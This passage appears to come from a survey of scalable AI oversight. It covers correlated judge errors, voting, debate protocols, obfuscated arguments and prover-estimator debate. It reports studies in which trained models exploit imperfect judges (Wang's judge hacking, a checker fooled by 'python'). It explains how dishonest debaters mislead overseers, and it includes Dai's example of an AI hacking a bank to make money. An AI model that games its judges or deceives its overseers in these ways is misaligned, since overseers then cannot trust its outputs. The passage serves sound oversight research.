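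Chen proves that such pairwise figures can't determine β. For example, three models might each get two of four yes-or-no questions wrong. If the first fails on questions 1 and 2, the second on 1 and 3, and the third on 1 and 4, every pair shares one failure and all three fail on question 1. If the third fails on 2 and 3 instead, every pair still shares one failure, but there is no question that all three get wrong. Yet the majority vote is wrong on three questions in the second case and only one in the first. A low β therefore leaves room for improvement, but doesn't guarantee that a vote will achieve it.

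Real votes often fall far short of the ceiling, which is the share of questions that at least one voter gets right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

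One can also ask how many independent votes a panel is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With φ = 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.18, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72 per cent of the time, against a prediction of about 94 per cent for independent judges with the same individual accuracy. Its best member scored 71.8 per cent alone. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one question in eleven. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of these "errors" are defensible readings. But Kohli's prediction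 already allowed for how much people disagreed about each question, and this explained only about 7 per cent of the gap.

Better models may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Some of this agreement is expected because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But the more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched, even if they came from different companies. An overseer who upgrades every delegate therefore gets fewer errors, but a second delegate is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

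Many overseers hope to avoid this by taking the second opinion from a different model family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested the idea on 15 models. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two independent checkers that each accept 10 per cent of false claims would both accept 1 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they would both accept 3.7 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that derive a verdict from a model's internal activity. Choosing the second model from another family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a second kind of probe, the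 correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. A checker from another family can be less accurate, which cancels the benefit of its different errors, so accuracy is a better guide than family for choosing a second checker.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is greater. If two models both accept both claims, they have certainly made an error together. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, this method can't distinguish their error from agreement on the right answer.

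### A million steps without an error

Despite these findings, voting among copies of a single model worked almost perfectly in one experiment. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The leading reasoning models of the time could reliably solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

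Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The copy saw the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. For each step, the system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

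pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The model's error rate was on the order of one in a thousand. At exactly that rate, a lead of two votes would leave about a one-in-a-million chance of error per step, and the whole run would have about a 35 per cent chance of success. A lead of three would lower the chance of error per step to about one in a billion and raise the chance of success to 99.9 per cent. The researchers used a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a billion steps would need a lead of four.

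This depends on the copies making mistakes on different steps, and mostly they did. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. In the full run a few steps were hard to settle, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers had noticed that a copy whose reasoning has gone wrong tends to write too much or break the required format, so the system discarded any answer that was too long or badly formatted. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10 per cent of the time. When the researchers kept the long and badly formatted answers in their analysis, the first two votes on a step were both wrong far more often than independent errors would explain. Discarding those answers removed some of these shared errors.

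The task was also unusually suitable. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no copy had to plan. The position of the 20 disks contains everything a copy needs to know, so splitting the task lost no context. Each step had one right answer, and the system could count votes by exact match. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could measure the error rate on a sample of steps and choose k before paying for the full run. In the caffeine review, "how long did this trial run?" comes close to these conditions, but "is this flaw clear?" does not, because experts may give differently worded answers that are all reasonable, or share a blind spot that extra votes would not reveal.

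Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution (following a plan) from insight (devising one) and say that the experiment tested only execution. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, using copies that also propose and vote on ways to split the problem. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) interprets the Hanoi result as redundancy that keeps errors from building up over a long task. Its model doesn't cover debate in general, because debaters' messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

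### When the person checking slips

Voting requires several answers to the same question, which is expensive when the delegate is a person. Zhang and colleagues' protocol, in which a human checks an AI system's claim one detail at a time, instead accounts for the chance of a slip when calculating how much evidence each passed check provides.

Let q be the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and c the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. In the worst case, a botched check always passes. A false claim therefore passes with probability at most

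q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, and a single failed check rejects the claim. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk they will tolerate of accepting a false claim. If the claim is false, the score can't rise on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. With δ = 0.05, the person therefore accepts a false claim at most 5 per cent of the time, whatever the AI system says.

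Slips harm true claims more than they weaken protection against false ones. Suppose each check, done correctly, catches a false claim half the time, δ is 0.05 and the AI system always answers properly. A person who performs 99 per cent of checks correctly needs five checks, and a true claim is guaranteed a 95 per cent chance of acceptance. A person who performs only 80 per cent correctly needs six checks for the same protection against false claims, but the guarantee for a true claim drops to 26 per cent. The review must therefore be long enough to catch false claims but short enough to be fair to true ones. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, any length from two to 11 checks meets both targets, while in another no length does. If someone who is right 90 per cent of the time reviews a schedule with 100 requirements, checking one at a time, the review needs more than 300 checks, which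 leaves a true claim almost no guaranteed chance of acceptance.

Splitting can still be better than one big check. Zhang and colleagues imagine a person checking a claimed product of two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). Multiplying the matrices directly would expose any error, but the person does this correctly only 93.8 per cent of the time, so a false claim could get through up to 6.2 per cent of the time. The person can instead multiply both sides by a random list of numbers and compare the results, which is much less work and catches a wrong product at least half the time. Five such checks reduce the risk to 3.3 per cent and still accept a true claim at least 91 per cent of the time. These figures depend on assumptions about how tiring each method is. If the direct multiplication were half as demanding as Zhang and colleagues assume, it would meet both targets too.

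The theorem doesn't require slips to be independent, but the figure c must hold for every check, whatever the AI system has said before it. An average over many people or many checks isn't enough. Someone who performs 99 per cent of checks correctly but always misreads times written in another time zone has no useful c, because the AI system can write the times in its answers that way.

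## Systematic errors and questions chosen to trigger them

A person who always misreads times written in another time zone could be right about 98 per cent of ordinary schedules and still be wrong about nearly everything an AI system shows them, if training rewards the system for getting its answers accepted.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, distinguishes two mixes of questions. The *natural distribution* is the mix people normally receive, and the *induced distribution* is the mix that reaches them at the leaves of a debate once the debaters have learned to play well. A low error rate on the first doesn't guarantee a low one on the second. If a delegate is wrong on a share ε of natural questions, and debate makes some questions c times as common as usual, the error rate can rise to cε. For example, an expert who overlooks a statistical mistake that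 appears in one study out of 50 is wrong about at most 2 per cent of ordinary studies. If a dishonest debater sends the expert only studies with this mistake, c is 50 and the expert can be wrong every time.

### What training does to a judge's error rate

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured this effect with small language models. A model with half a billion parameters wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a larger model judged them without seeing the right answers. Training rewarded the first model for solutions that the judge considered correct. The share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted rose from 27 to 86 per cent with a judge six times the first model's size, and from 16 to 47 per cent with a judge about fifteen times its size.

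After about 26 training steps, or some 1,650 attempted solutions, the smaller judge's error rate had risen halfway from its initial level to that of a judge that accepts everything. On problems kept out of training, it came to accept 91 per cent of the model's answers, up from 57, while the share that were correct fell from 33 to 25 per cent. The accepted solutions could look plausible. In one that fooled the larger judge, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

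These models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to stronger ones. But the model that fooled the judges was much smaller than they were, so an overseer can't assume that a less capable system won't fool a more capable delegate. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers isn't a reliable guide to how easily it can be fooled, either. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found that training exploited the more accurate of two related judges more often.

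Random errors do much less harm than systematic ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of training with imperfect automatic checkers and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, and the model still scored 72 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 per cent without errors. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent. Random errors do less harm because a model can't learn to cause them, whereas it can learn to write "python". Even so, a different model collapsed when random errors affected only 30 per cent of the rewards.

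### How much a few wrong verdicts can cost

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that learning through debate can be unusually sensitive to wrong verdicts. In their model, the debaters don't know the judge's standards at the start. In each round they receive a question, propose an answer and argue about it. The judge then announces which answer the arguments support, but nobody tells the debaters whether their answer was right.

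Let d be the number of mistakes the best fixed strategy may have to make before it learns the right answers from a judge who is never wrong. If the judge is wrong in k rounds, then on some problems every learner must make on the order of d·k mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, the number of mistakes can stay close to k plus terms that grow more slowly. Over a long run, the learner's error rate then approaches the rate of wrong feedback, whereas in debate it may stay many times higher.

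The proof uses a problem with a single question. The right answer is "yes" if one particular argument convinces the judge and "no" otherwise. Suppose there are 40 candidate arguments and the debaters can try two in each round. They can try them all in 20 rounds, and if they alternate between guessing "yes" and "no" in the meantime, they make ten mistakes. If the judge may fail to recognise the decisive argument up to five times, the debaters have to try every argument six times, which takes 120 rounds and leads to 60 mistakes. The judge's five possible errors add 50 mistakes because the debaters can't tell where the judge will go wrong, so they have to repeat every argument.

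In a second example, the same answer is right for every question, and the judge reaches it for three of the four possible pairs of arguments. If the debaters choose their arguments at random and answer with the majority of past verdicts, they will make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many rounds they play. But if the judge announces the wrong answer in a random third of the rounds, the right answer comes up in only two-thirds of three-quarters of the rounds, which is half. The verdicts then contain no information about which answer is right, and the debaters will keep being wrong half the time.

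Lechner and colleagues also show that the damage can be limited, by giving a strategy that makes at most 16dk mistakes on average if the two debaters cooperate instead of competing. The problems in their proofs are artificial, and a language model that already knows a lot about which arguments convince people would have less to learn. Still, an overseer who knows that the judge is wrong in 1 per cent of rounds can't conclude that the trained system will be wrong about 1 per cent of the time.

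### Letting the opponent overwrite some answers

Irving splits the problem of safety in debate into two questions. The first is whether the full plan, with people answering every leaf, would be safe even if slightly disturbed. The second is whether training for debate produces a result of this kind. Systematic human error can ruin the full plan itself, before debate is involved.

His 2025 proposal tries to make the debate protocol deal with some of these errors. It starts from a plan that would be safe if the human-judgement oracle H made no mistakes, and assumes that

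Pr(H is wrong about x) ≤ ε,

where x is a question drawn from some distribution μ. The assumption puts a limit on how many errors there are but doesn't say where they are. If overseers know that people are bad at a certain kind of question, they can deal with that separately.

Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Before they begin, Bob chooses a classifier R that rejects at most an ε-fraction of the questions in μ. Whenever the debate would use H's answer to a rejected question, Bob may replace it with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that works no matter which questions Bob rejects and which answers he substitutes.

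The protocol works because Bob can correct H's mistakes. H errs on at most an ε-fraction of questions, so Bob's rule can reject exactly those answers and replace them with the right ones. Alice then loses if the statement is false according to the plan with correct answers. She can also lose with a true statement, since Bob is free to replace correct answers with wrong ones. To be sure of winning, she needs an argument that survives H's errors and Bob's changes together, which can make up to a 2ε-fraction of the answers wrong.

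Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it, and ε is 5 per cent, so Bob can overwrite four answers. If people judge that 66 papers support the claim, he can reduce the count to 62 and Alice still wins, but if they judge that 52 do, he can reduce it to 48 and she loses. If the claim needed the support of all 99 papers, one changed answer would defeat it. The protocol therefore favours arguments that have much more evidence than they need.

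*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a similar condition to do without the second debater. It calls a computation *ε-robust* if changing up to an ε-fraction of the oracle answers it uses never changes its output. An AI system can then falsify the result only by lying about more than that fraction, so checking about 1/ε answers at random has a good chance of finding a lie. For ε = 5 per cent, 20 checks would find one about 64 per cent of the time, and 60 checks about 95 per cent. Li and colleagues relate ε-robustness to the limits on sensitivity in their own debate protocol.

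They argue that people make so many mistakes that a result wouldn't mean much if a few mistakes could overturn it. To make a task more robust, they suggest rephrasing its questions or asking several people and taking the majority view. As with voting among copies, this doesn't remove errors that everyone shares.

### A saved copy of Bob

Bob can't write his classifier down, because it has to cover every possible question. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the question under debate but before the argument begins. To find out whether the classifier rejects a question, the judge asks Cliff, then resets him to his saved state so that he doesn't remember being asked.

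Without the reset, Cliff could change his rule as he went along and reject whatever answers helped Alice. Alice and Bob continue from the point at which Cliff was saved, so they can learn to predict what he will reject. The judge also draws questions from μ and checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many of them. This takes no human effort because it requires only Cliff's verdicts, not the right answers.

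Irving points out that Cliff has to work out before the debate which human answers will matter and which of them are wrong. Building up the rule during the debate, as the argument moves down the tree, might help. But the same question can come up in different branches, so the judge can't simply give each branch its own share of the allowance, and Irving didn't know how to solve this.

Real debaters also have limited computing power, so Bob can use only rules that he can compute. People's errors may not follow a pattern simple enough for him to describe. For example, an expert might misjudge studies for many unrelated reasons. Irving suspected that some useful guarantee would still hold under these limits, but he wasn't confident.

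The last gap is the choice of μ. Developers can observe the induced distribution by watching trained debaters, but they may not know the natural one. If μ is the natural distribution, people can satisfy the assumption and still be wrong about most of the questions they get in an ordinary debate, because trained debaters might concentrate on a strange cluster of questions that people normally almost never see. Bob's allowance could cover such a cluster, but it would also let him overwrite the correct answers there. If μ is the induced distribution, the assumption covers the questions people get in debates, but tests on ordinary questions give little evidence for it. Changing the protocol may also change how the debaters play, and therefore which questions people have to answer reliably.

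### Wei Dai's objections

Irving wanted an assumption about people that experiments could verify. Wei Dai asked how any experiment could establish ε, since overseers want to ask people many questions for which nobody has an answer key.

Irving gave two replies. A larger team with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers, and developers who know μ can then learn something about ε by comparing these with the usual answers. Otherwise, they can raise ε until the system stops making progress on the task they need it for, such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little, though Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

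Both replies leave much of the problem unsolved. Comparison with a better team reveals only the errors that team doesn't share, so it may underestimate the error rate. The second method finds the largest error rate that a useful system can tolerate, which may be lower than people's actual error rate.

Dai's other objection is an analogy with computer programs. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, so suppose H is an oracle for this question instead of a person. Alice claims that a particular program T stops, and μ weights all programs equally. The answers that bear on T concern a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can reject them all and stay well within his allowance. Alice is then left with only what she can prove without the oracle.

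Dai asked whether Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the question, because the objection depends on the answer. In the version with Cliff, Bob does, since the protocol begins with the question and saves Bob afterwards. Irving's reply addressed ε but not the analogy.

The objection also seems to apply to the caffeine review. Its 297 leaves are about particular studies and make up a tiny share of the questions people normally answer. If μ covers all those questions, Bob could overwrite every leaf. Chen and colleagues avoid this by counting errors as a share of the answers one computation uses, which would limit Bob to 14 of the 297 when ε is 5 per cent. But this makes the assumption much more demanding, because people must then be right about at least 95 per cent of the leaves in *every* review, including reviews of subjects they understand badly.

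In another exchange, Dai worried that debate would push people into unfamiliar territory, where they either answer in confusion or need a long time for philosophical reflection. Irving hoped for protocols that report uncertainty when questions differ too much from those people answer well. He drew an analogy to physicists, who could say at which speeds and sizes they had tested Newton's laws before anyone had a better theory. An overseer might likewise accept an argument that a question lies outside the tested range, but would then get no answer to it, even if the AI system knew one.

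Dai doubted that anyone could determine where human philosophical judgement is reliable. Irving accepted that his approach would fail if success depended on the better theory, for instance in competition with AI systems built by less careful developers. He thought there was a reasonable chance of avoiding that situation.

A single ε also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. Roger Dearnaley, another reader, noted that people make more mistakes when they are ill, tired or rushed, and that these mistakes are mostly random, while manipulation can produce errors in a chosen direction. Irving's H is a fixed function of the question, so it doesn't account for Alice flattering a judge into a wrong answer, where the error rate depends on what she says as well as what she asks.

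### Keeping each input small

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano proposes a different defence called *security amplification*, which means combining delegates into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. He defines an *attack* as a series of messages that makes a delegate stop cooperating with the person it is talking to. For example, an argument might persuade someone to sabotage a project. The same argument would also persuade ten copies of that person, so just adding copies doesn't make the group harder to attack.

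The idea is to split every input into pieces so that no delegate reads all of it. Suppose a delegate goes wrong whenever it reads a certain phrase. If each word goes to a different copy of the delegate, and other copies work out the meaning from reports about the words, no copy has to see the phrase. An attacker would have to get the copies to produce the phrase themselves, which is harder, especially if they vary their wording at random.

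Christiano made this more precise with a measure of complexity. Let p(Q) be the probability that a well-meaning person who makes up questions at random will come up with Q. The complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log p(Q),

so rare questions are complex and common ones are simple. Splitting tends to produce simpler questions because the same piece can come from many different wholes. "When did this happen?" is a useful subquestion both for someone asking whether an event caused the Great Depression and for someone asking whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. In Christiano's set-up, if every question splits into 16 parts, a part is simpler than the question it came from as long as it could equally well have come from more than 32 different questions.

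The splitting ends at questions too simple to divide further. If all of these questions are safe, and the simplest attack on a person is more complex than any of these questions, the group will split up any attack before anyone reads it in full. Building groups out of such groups should make attacks even harder.

This depends on whether simple questions are safe, which red teams could test. Christiano estimated that one person writing a question every 30 seconds could produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people two million. People looking for attacks would find them perhaps ten to a thousand times as often as random questions would, so their questions could be as effective as 100 million (10⁸) random ones. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions wouldn't contain an attack on a careful, well-briefed person. He felt unsafe assuming this for 10³⁰ and didn't know where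 in between attacks would appear.

The judge in Wang's experiment failed after far fewer attempts, although it was a small model reading whole solutions rather than a careful person reading short questions. Short inputs can also make people easier to mislead. In Ought's experiment with film reviews, judges accepted false claims because short quotations left out context. A dishonest debater who can choose which excerpts the judge sees may be able to mislead the judge without an attack.

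### What the translator knows

Wei Dai uses translation as an example of how splitting a task can lose knowledge. A good translator has read many French sentences alongside their English versions and developed a feel for what sounds right. They can use this knowledge when they translate a whole sentence, but they can't write it down as rules. If the sentence is split among several people who each see one piece, none of them can use the knowledge, and the translation gets worse. Christiano accepts this, and adds that after enough rounds the system might not know French at all and could only recommend a dictionary.

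He proposed to go on splitting tasks anyway. This would produce what he calls an "impoverished overseer", who can answer only the billion or so most common questions. Enough copies of this overseer might still be able to reason about anything, even without any one person's expertise. They could then learn French from outside sources, such as books or human translators, and store what they had learned in a form that the whole system could use. It is an open question whether a set of such simple questions is enough for general reasoning, as it was for factored cognition.

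Dai thought the loss would go well beyond translation, because understanding what someone wants also depends on knowledge that people can't put into words. A delegate with a shallow grasp of a language often won't notice that a request has two meanings, so it will take the request too literally without knowing it. In Dai's example, a user asks an AI system to make some money, and the system hacks into a bank because it doesn't realise that the user would consider this immoral.

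Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence, and that a system could probably avoid such an obvious one. He cared more that the system keep informing the user and accepting correction, so that the user could fix its mistakes. Dai suspected that this also relies on tacit knowledge, because someone has to judge what the user would want to hear about and when to ask.

The system faces the same choice when it learns from outside experts. If it shows an expert long, complicated material, it may mislead them and then learn from their mistaken answers, but if it shows them only small pieces, it won't get the knowledge that depends on seeing the whole. Dai therefore saw no clear way to safely teach a system how to be helpful and leave the user in control.

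### Messages that spread up the tree

Splitting up the input doesn't protect a tree from messages that start inside it, such as persuasive falsehoods that delegates may pass up the tree. In Wentworth's example, a delegate far down the tree ignores its subtask and argues that the person at the top urgently needs to know something.

A large tree gives such messages many chances to arise. Suppose each overseer reads ten replies and the tree has six levels, and therefore a million leaves. If one leaf in 100,000 returns an alarming falsehood that every reader considers more important than anything else they received, the tree will contain about ten of these, and at least one will almost certainly reach the top. Averaging the million replies would have made ten bad ones harmless. The errors start out random but become systematic because of how delegates choose what to pass on.

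Christiano had already listed this kind of selection as a way for a group to go wrong even when each member is cooperative. He thought applying reliability and security amplification to whole groups would probably solve it, but said the tools for analysing the problem were missing. A participant in the discussion with Wentworth suggested that trees are especially vulnerable because they rarely test their ideas against the world, and proposed giving the delegates a laboratory. Experiments would expose some falsehoods, but Wentworth expected even well-meaning people to avoid tests that might prove them wrong. A message is also more likely to be passed on if its author has left out the contrary evidence.

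An overseer could also allow only replies too short to contain an argument, such as a number or a "yes" or "no". This would stop most of these messages, but it would also stop a delegate from reporting that the question is mistaken, as the search agent should have done when its orchestrator mistook *The Calamity Club* for a film.

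## Flawed decompositions whose flaw nobody can find

A debate can reach the wrong verdict even if the judge answers every question correctly. Suppose Alice claims that a certain 617-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes that neither debater knows. She says that no number from 2 up to its square root divides it. Bob knows from a quick test that she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds factors this large in a reasonable time. Alice splits the range in half, and Bob has to say which half contains a factor. He guesses, she splits that half again, and after about 1,024 rounds a single candidate is left. The judge divides the number by it, correctly finds a remainder and rules for Alice.

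Her argument has about 10³⁰⁸ leaves, and only one of them is false. The judge answers all the others as an ideal oracle would. This is an obfuscated argument, because both debaters know it contains a flaw but neither can find it. The problem didn't arise in the earlier prime-counting debate, because Bob had unlimited computing power and always knew which half was wrong.

### Two oracles

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* derives the problem from a model with two oracles. H again stands for human judgement, and D for the rules of thumb that the debaters learned in training. Either oracle may return "yes", "no" or "I don't know". D can answer everything that H can, and more. Each answer from D also has a justification in steps that people can judge, but it may be extremely long, so the debaters expand only the answers in dispute.

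But the second oracle gives Alice a new way to lie. When every answer came from H, Bob could predict the right answer to any question and see where hers differed. Now she can write "no factor here" for an interval where D returns "I don't know". Bob gets the same reply from D, so he can't tell which of her answers is false. He would have to check them all, which takes as much work as writing out the whole justification.

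Bob might instead try to show that Alice is only pretending to know. He could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice for the factors of the product. If the copy claims to know and gets it wrong, Bob can prove it, because he chose the primes. He can't do this for every kind of question. Some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble text into random-looking strings, are so hard that Bob couldn't produce even one example with a known solution. A reader pointed out that the fresh copy could also reply "I don't know". Irving answered that this would count against Alice only if someone could show that the two problems were equally hard, and that he and Brown-Cohen didn't know how to show this.

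### Debates about physics

The problem had already come up in debates between people. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions, including ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the debate questions were hard for them. The researchers had already changed the rules to stop simpler tricks. For example, to stop debaters from using a vague term and deciding later what it meant, they let the opponent question a debater's team-mate who had seen only the early part of the debate. These changes didn't stop obfuscated arguments. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every physics question they had studied.

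In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the dishonest debater picks a related subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if it is wrong. They assert the subclaim, argue that it supports their answer, and repeat. A version in formal logic shows why this works. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater can split each claim again in the same way, and exactly one of the resulting claims will always be false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and someone who can't tell whether the chosen statements are true can only guess which one is false.

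Honest arguments can look much like flawed ones. The researchers drew up two honest trees that each had around 30 nodes when less than half finished, and an error in any of many nodes could have undermined the whole argument. To rule for the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure about a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect. Even if each of 60 independent steps were 99 per cent likely to be right, all of them would be right only about 55 per cent of the time.

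The dishonest debater can also claim, as the honest one does, that an argument has a flaw it can't find. Suppose the honest side proves that a number has factors by defending a primality test. The dishonest side replies that the proof must contain an error but can't say where. Barnes and Christiano don't think this would work for prime numbers, because a judge could learn that checking such a proof is much easier than finding factors. If nobody finds an error in the proof, that is evidence that there isn't one. But in physics, an expert may feel that an argument takes a needlessly messy approach and have no way to explain this to a judge who hasn't solved hundreds of similar problems.

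An overseer could reject every long argument in which each step matters. This would give the scheme *soundness*, because liars could no longer win with such arguments. But the scheme would lack *completeness*, the property that the honest side can win when it is right, because honest debaters would lose whenever the truth has only arguments of this kind. Barnes and Christiano concluded that overseers can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaw, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to make it fail. They believed many important decisions have no such argument. They expected amplification to have the same problem, because a tree may contain questions the model can't answer, and an overseer may not be able to tell this tree from a good one without expanding all of it.

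The evidence comes from a small group of researchers and contractors, who hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Irving said in 2025 that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes would prefer experiments that use well-trained judges and test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, instead of whether it beats a baseline.

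### Estimating instead of searching

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question, and Bob, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that the answer is "yes". Alice splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. Alice splits that subclaim next, and in the last round a person answers the remaining question.

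In each round, the protocol compares Bob's earlier estimate for a claim with what his new estimates for its subclaims imply. Alice earns the difference if the earlier estimate was wrong in the direction she named, and loses it if the error was in the other direction. In the last round, the person's answer replaces the new estimates. Bob loses whatever Alice earns. Alice also gets a small reward at the start that depends on how well her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

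Suppose Alice defends a computer program made of 100 functions. Both debaters can see that it gives wrong results, but neither can tell which function is faulty. Bob says exactly one is faulty and each has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty. Alice picks a function and says Bob's 99 per cent estimate that it works is too low. If a person checks the function, Alice gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so her average gain is zero. She does no better by saying the estimate is too high, so Bob can prevent her from gaining on average even though he doesn't know where the flaw is.

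The general proof shows that Bob can always give probabilities that Alice can't tell apart from the truth. The proof starts with Bob treating every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever Alice has a test that distinguishes his probabilities from the true answers, the proof adjusts them to reduce the difference. Each adjustment makes progress, so the process ends after a limited number of steps. Nobody could carry out this process, because it requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists and that he doesn't need much more computation than Alice.

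The bound on Bob's size contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per split. The factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and has 90 digits for 99, so the theorem assumes that q stays small. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and only for a Bob who has adapted to Alice's particular strategy. The paper therefore recommends updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice.

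Real training may not find the honest strategies. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on games of this kind, and the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about how optimal players would behave, not whether training produces them.

### Why honest arguments must be stable

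A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. Suppose the main claim depends on all 99 of its subclaims, and all are true. Bob says the main claim is false because exactly one subclaim is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. His figures are consistent, and his estimate for each subclaim is off by only about 1 per cent, so Alice earns almost nothing by challenging it. An honest Bob would say exactly the same thing about an obfuscated argument, so the protocol can't distinguish the two cases.

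Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. A split is *ρ-stable* if, whenever Bob's estimate for each subclaim is off by at most ε, the resulting answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε. The value of ρ is q if the main claim needs all q subclaims to be true, and about 4 if it needs only a majority and two-thirds of them are true.

When ρ is small, Bob can't hide a large error by splitting it into small ones. Suppose ρ is 4 and his estimate for the main claim is off by 0.8. To stay consistent, he must be off by at least 0.2 on some subclaim, and then by at least 0.05 one level further down. The protocol multiplies the rewards by four in each round, so he gains nothing by splitting the error. An honest Alice who always challenges his worst estimate has a positive expected reward.

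This reward is small. With d levels it is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, which is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and d is 3, so training needs many debates to distinguish honesty from lying. But developers can tell whether training has worked from Alice's average reward, which stays below a known level if she often lies.

If Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them, even when they are correct. Stability therefore matters for completeness but not for soundness, and Alice needs only one stable argument for each true claim. The definition of stability has changed since 2025. The first version of the paper used conditional probabilities (Bob's estimate for each subclaim given the ones before it), which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version from July 2026 uses a separate overall probability for each subclaim.

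In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) gave a reason to expect that stable arguments exist. They proved that, under the original definition, an argument has a stable version whenever enough independent evidence supports each claim at the bottom of the tree. They constructed this version using von Neumann's method of majority voting.

The result depends heavily on independence. A majority of three independent pieces of evidence, each with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. If Bob may say that the pieces fail in pairs, he can keep each piece's chance of error at 10 per cent but raise the majority's to 15 per cent. The corrected definition allows this, and the corrected paper no longer contains the construction. Brown-Cohen and Irving had already asked whether a human judge could tell if three pieces of evidence were independent.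 Independence seems easy to misjudge, given that the nine language models were worth only about two independent votes.

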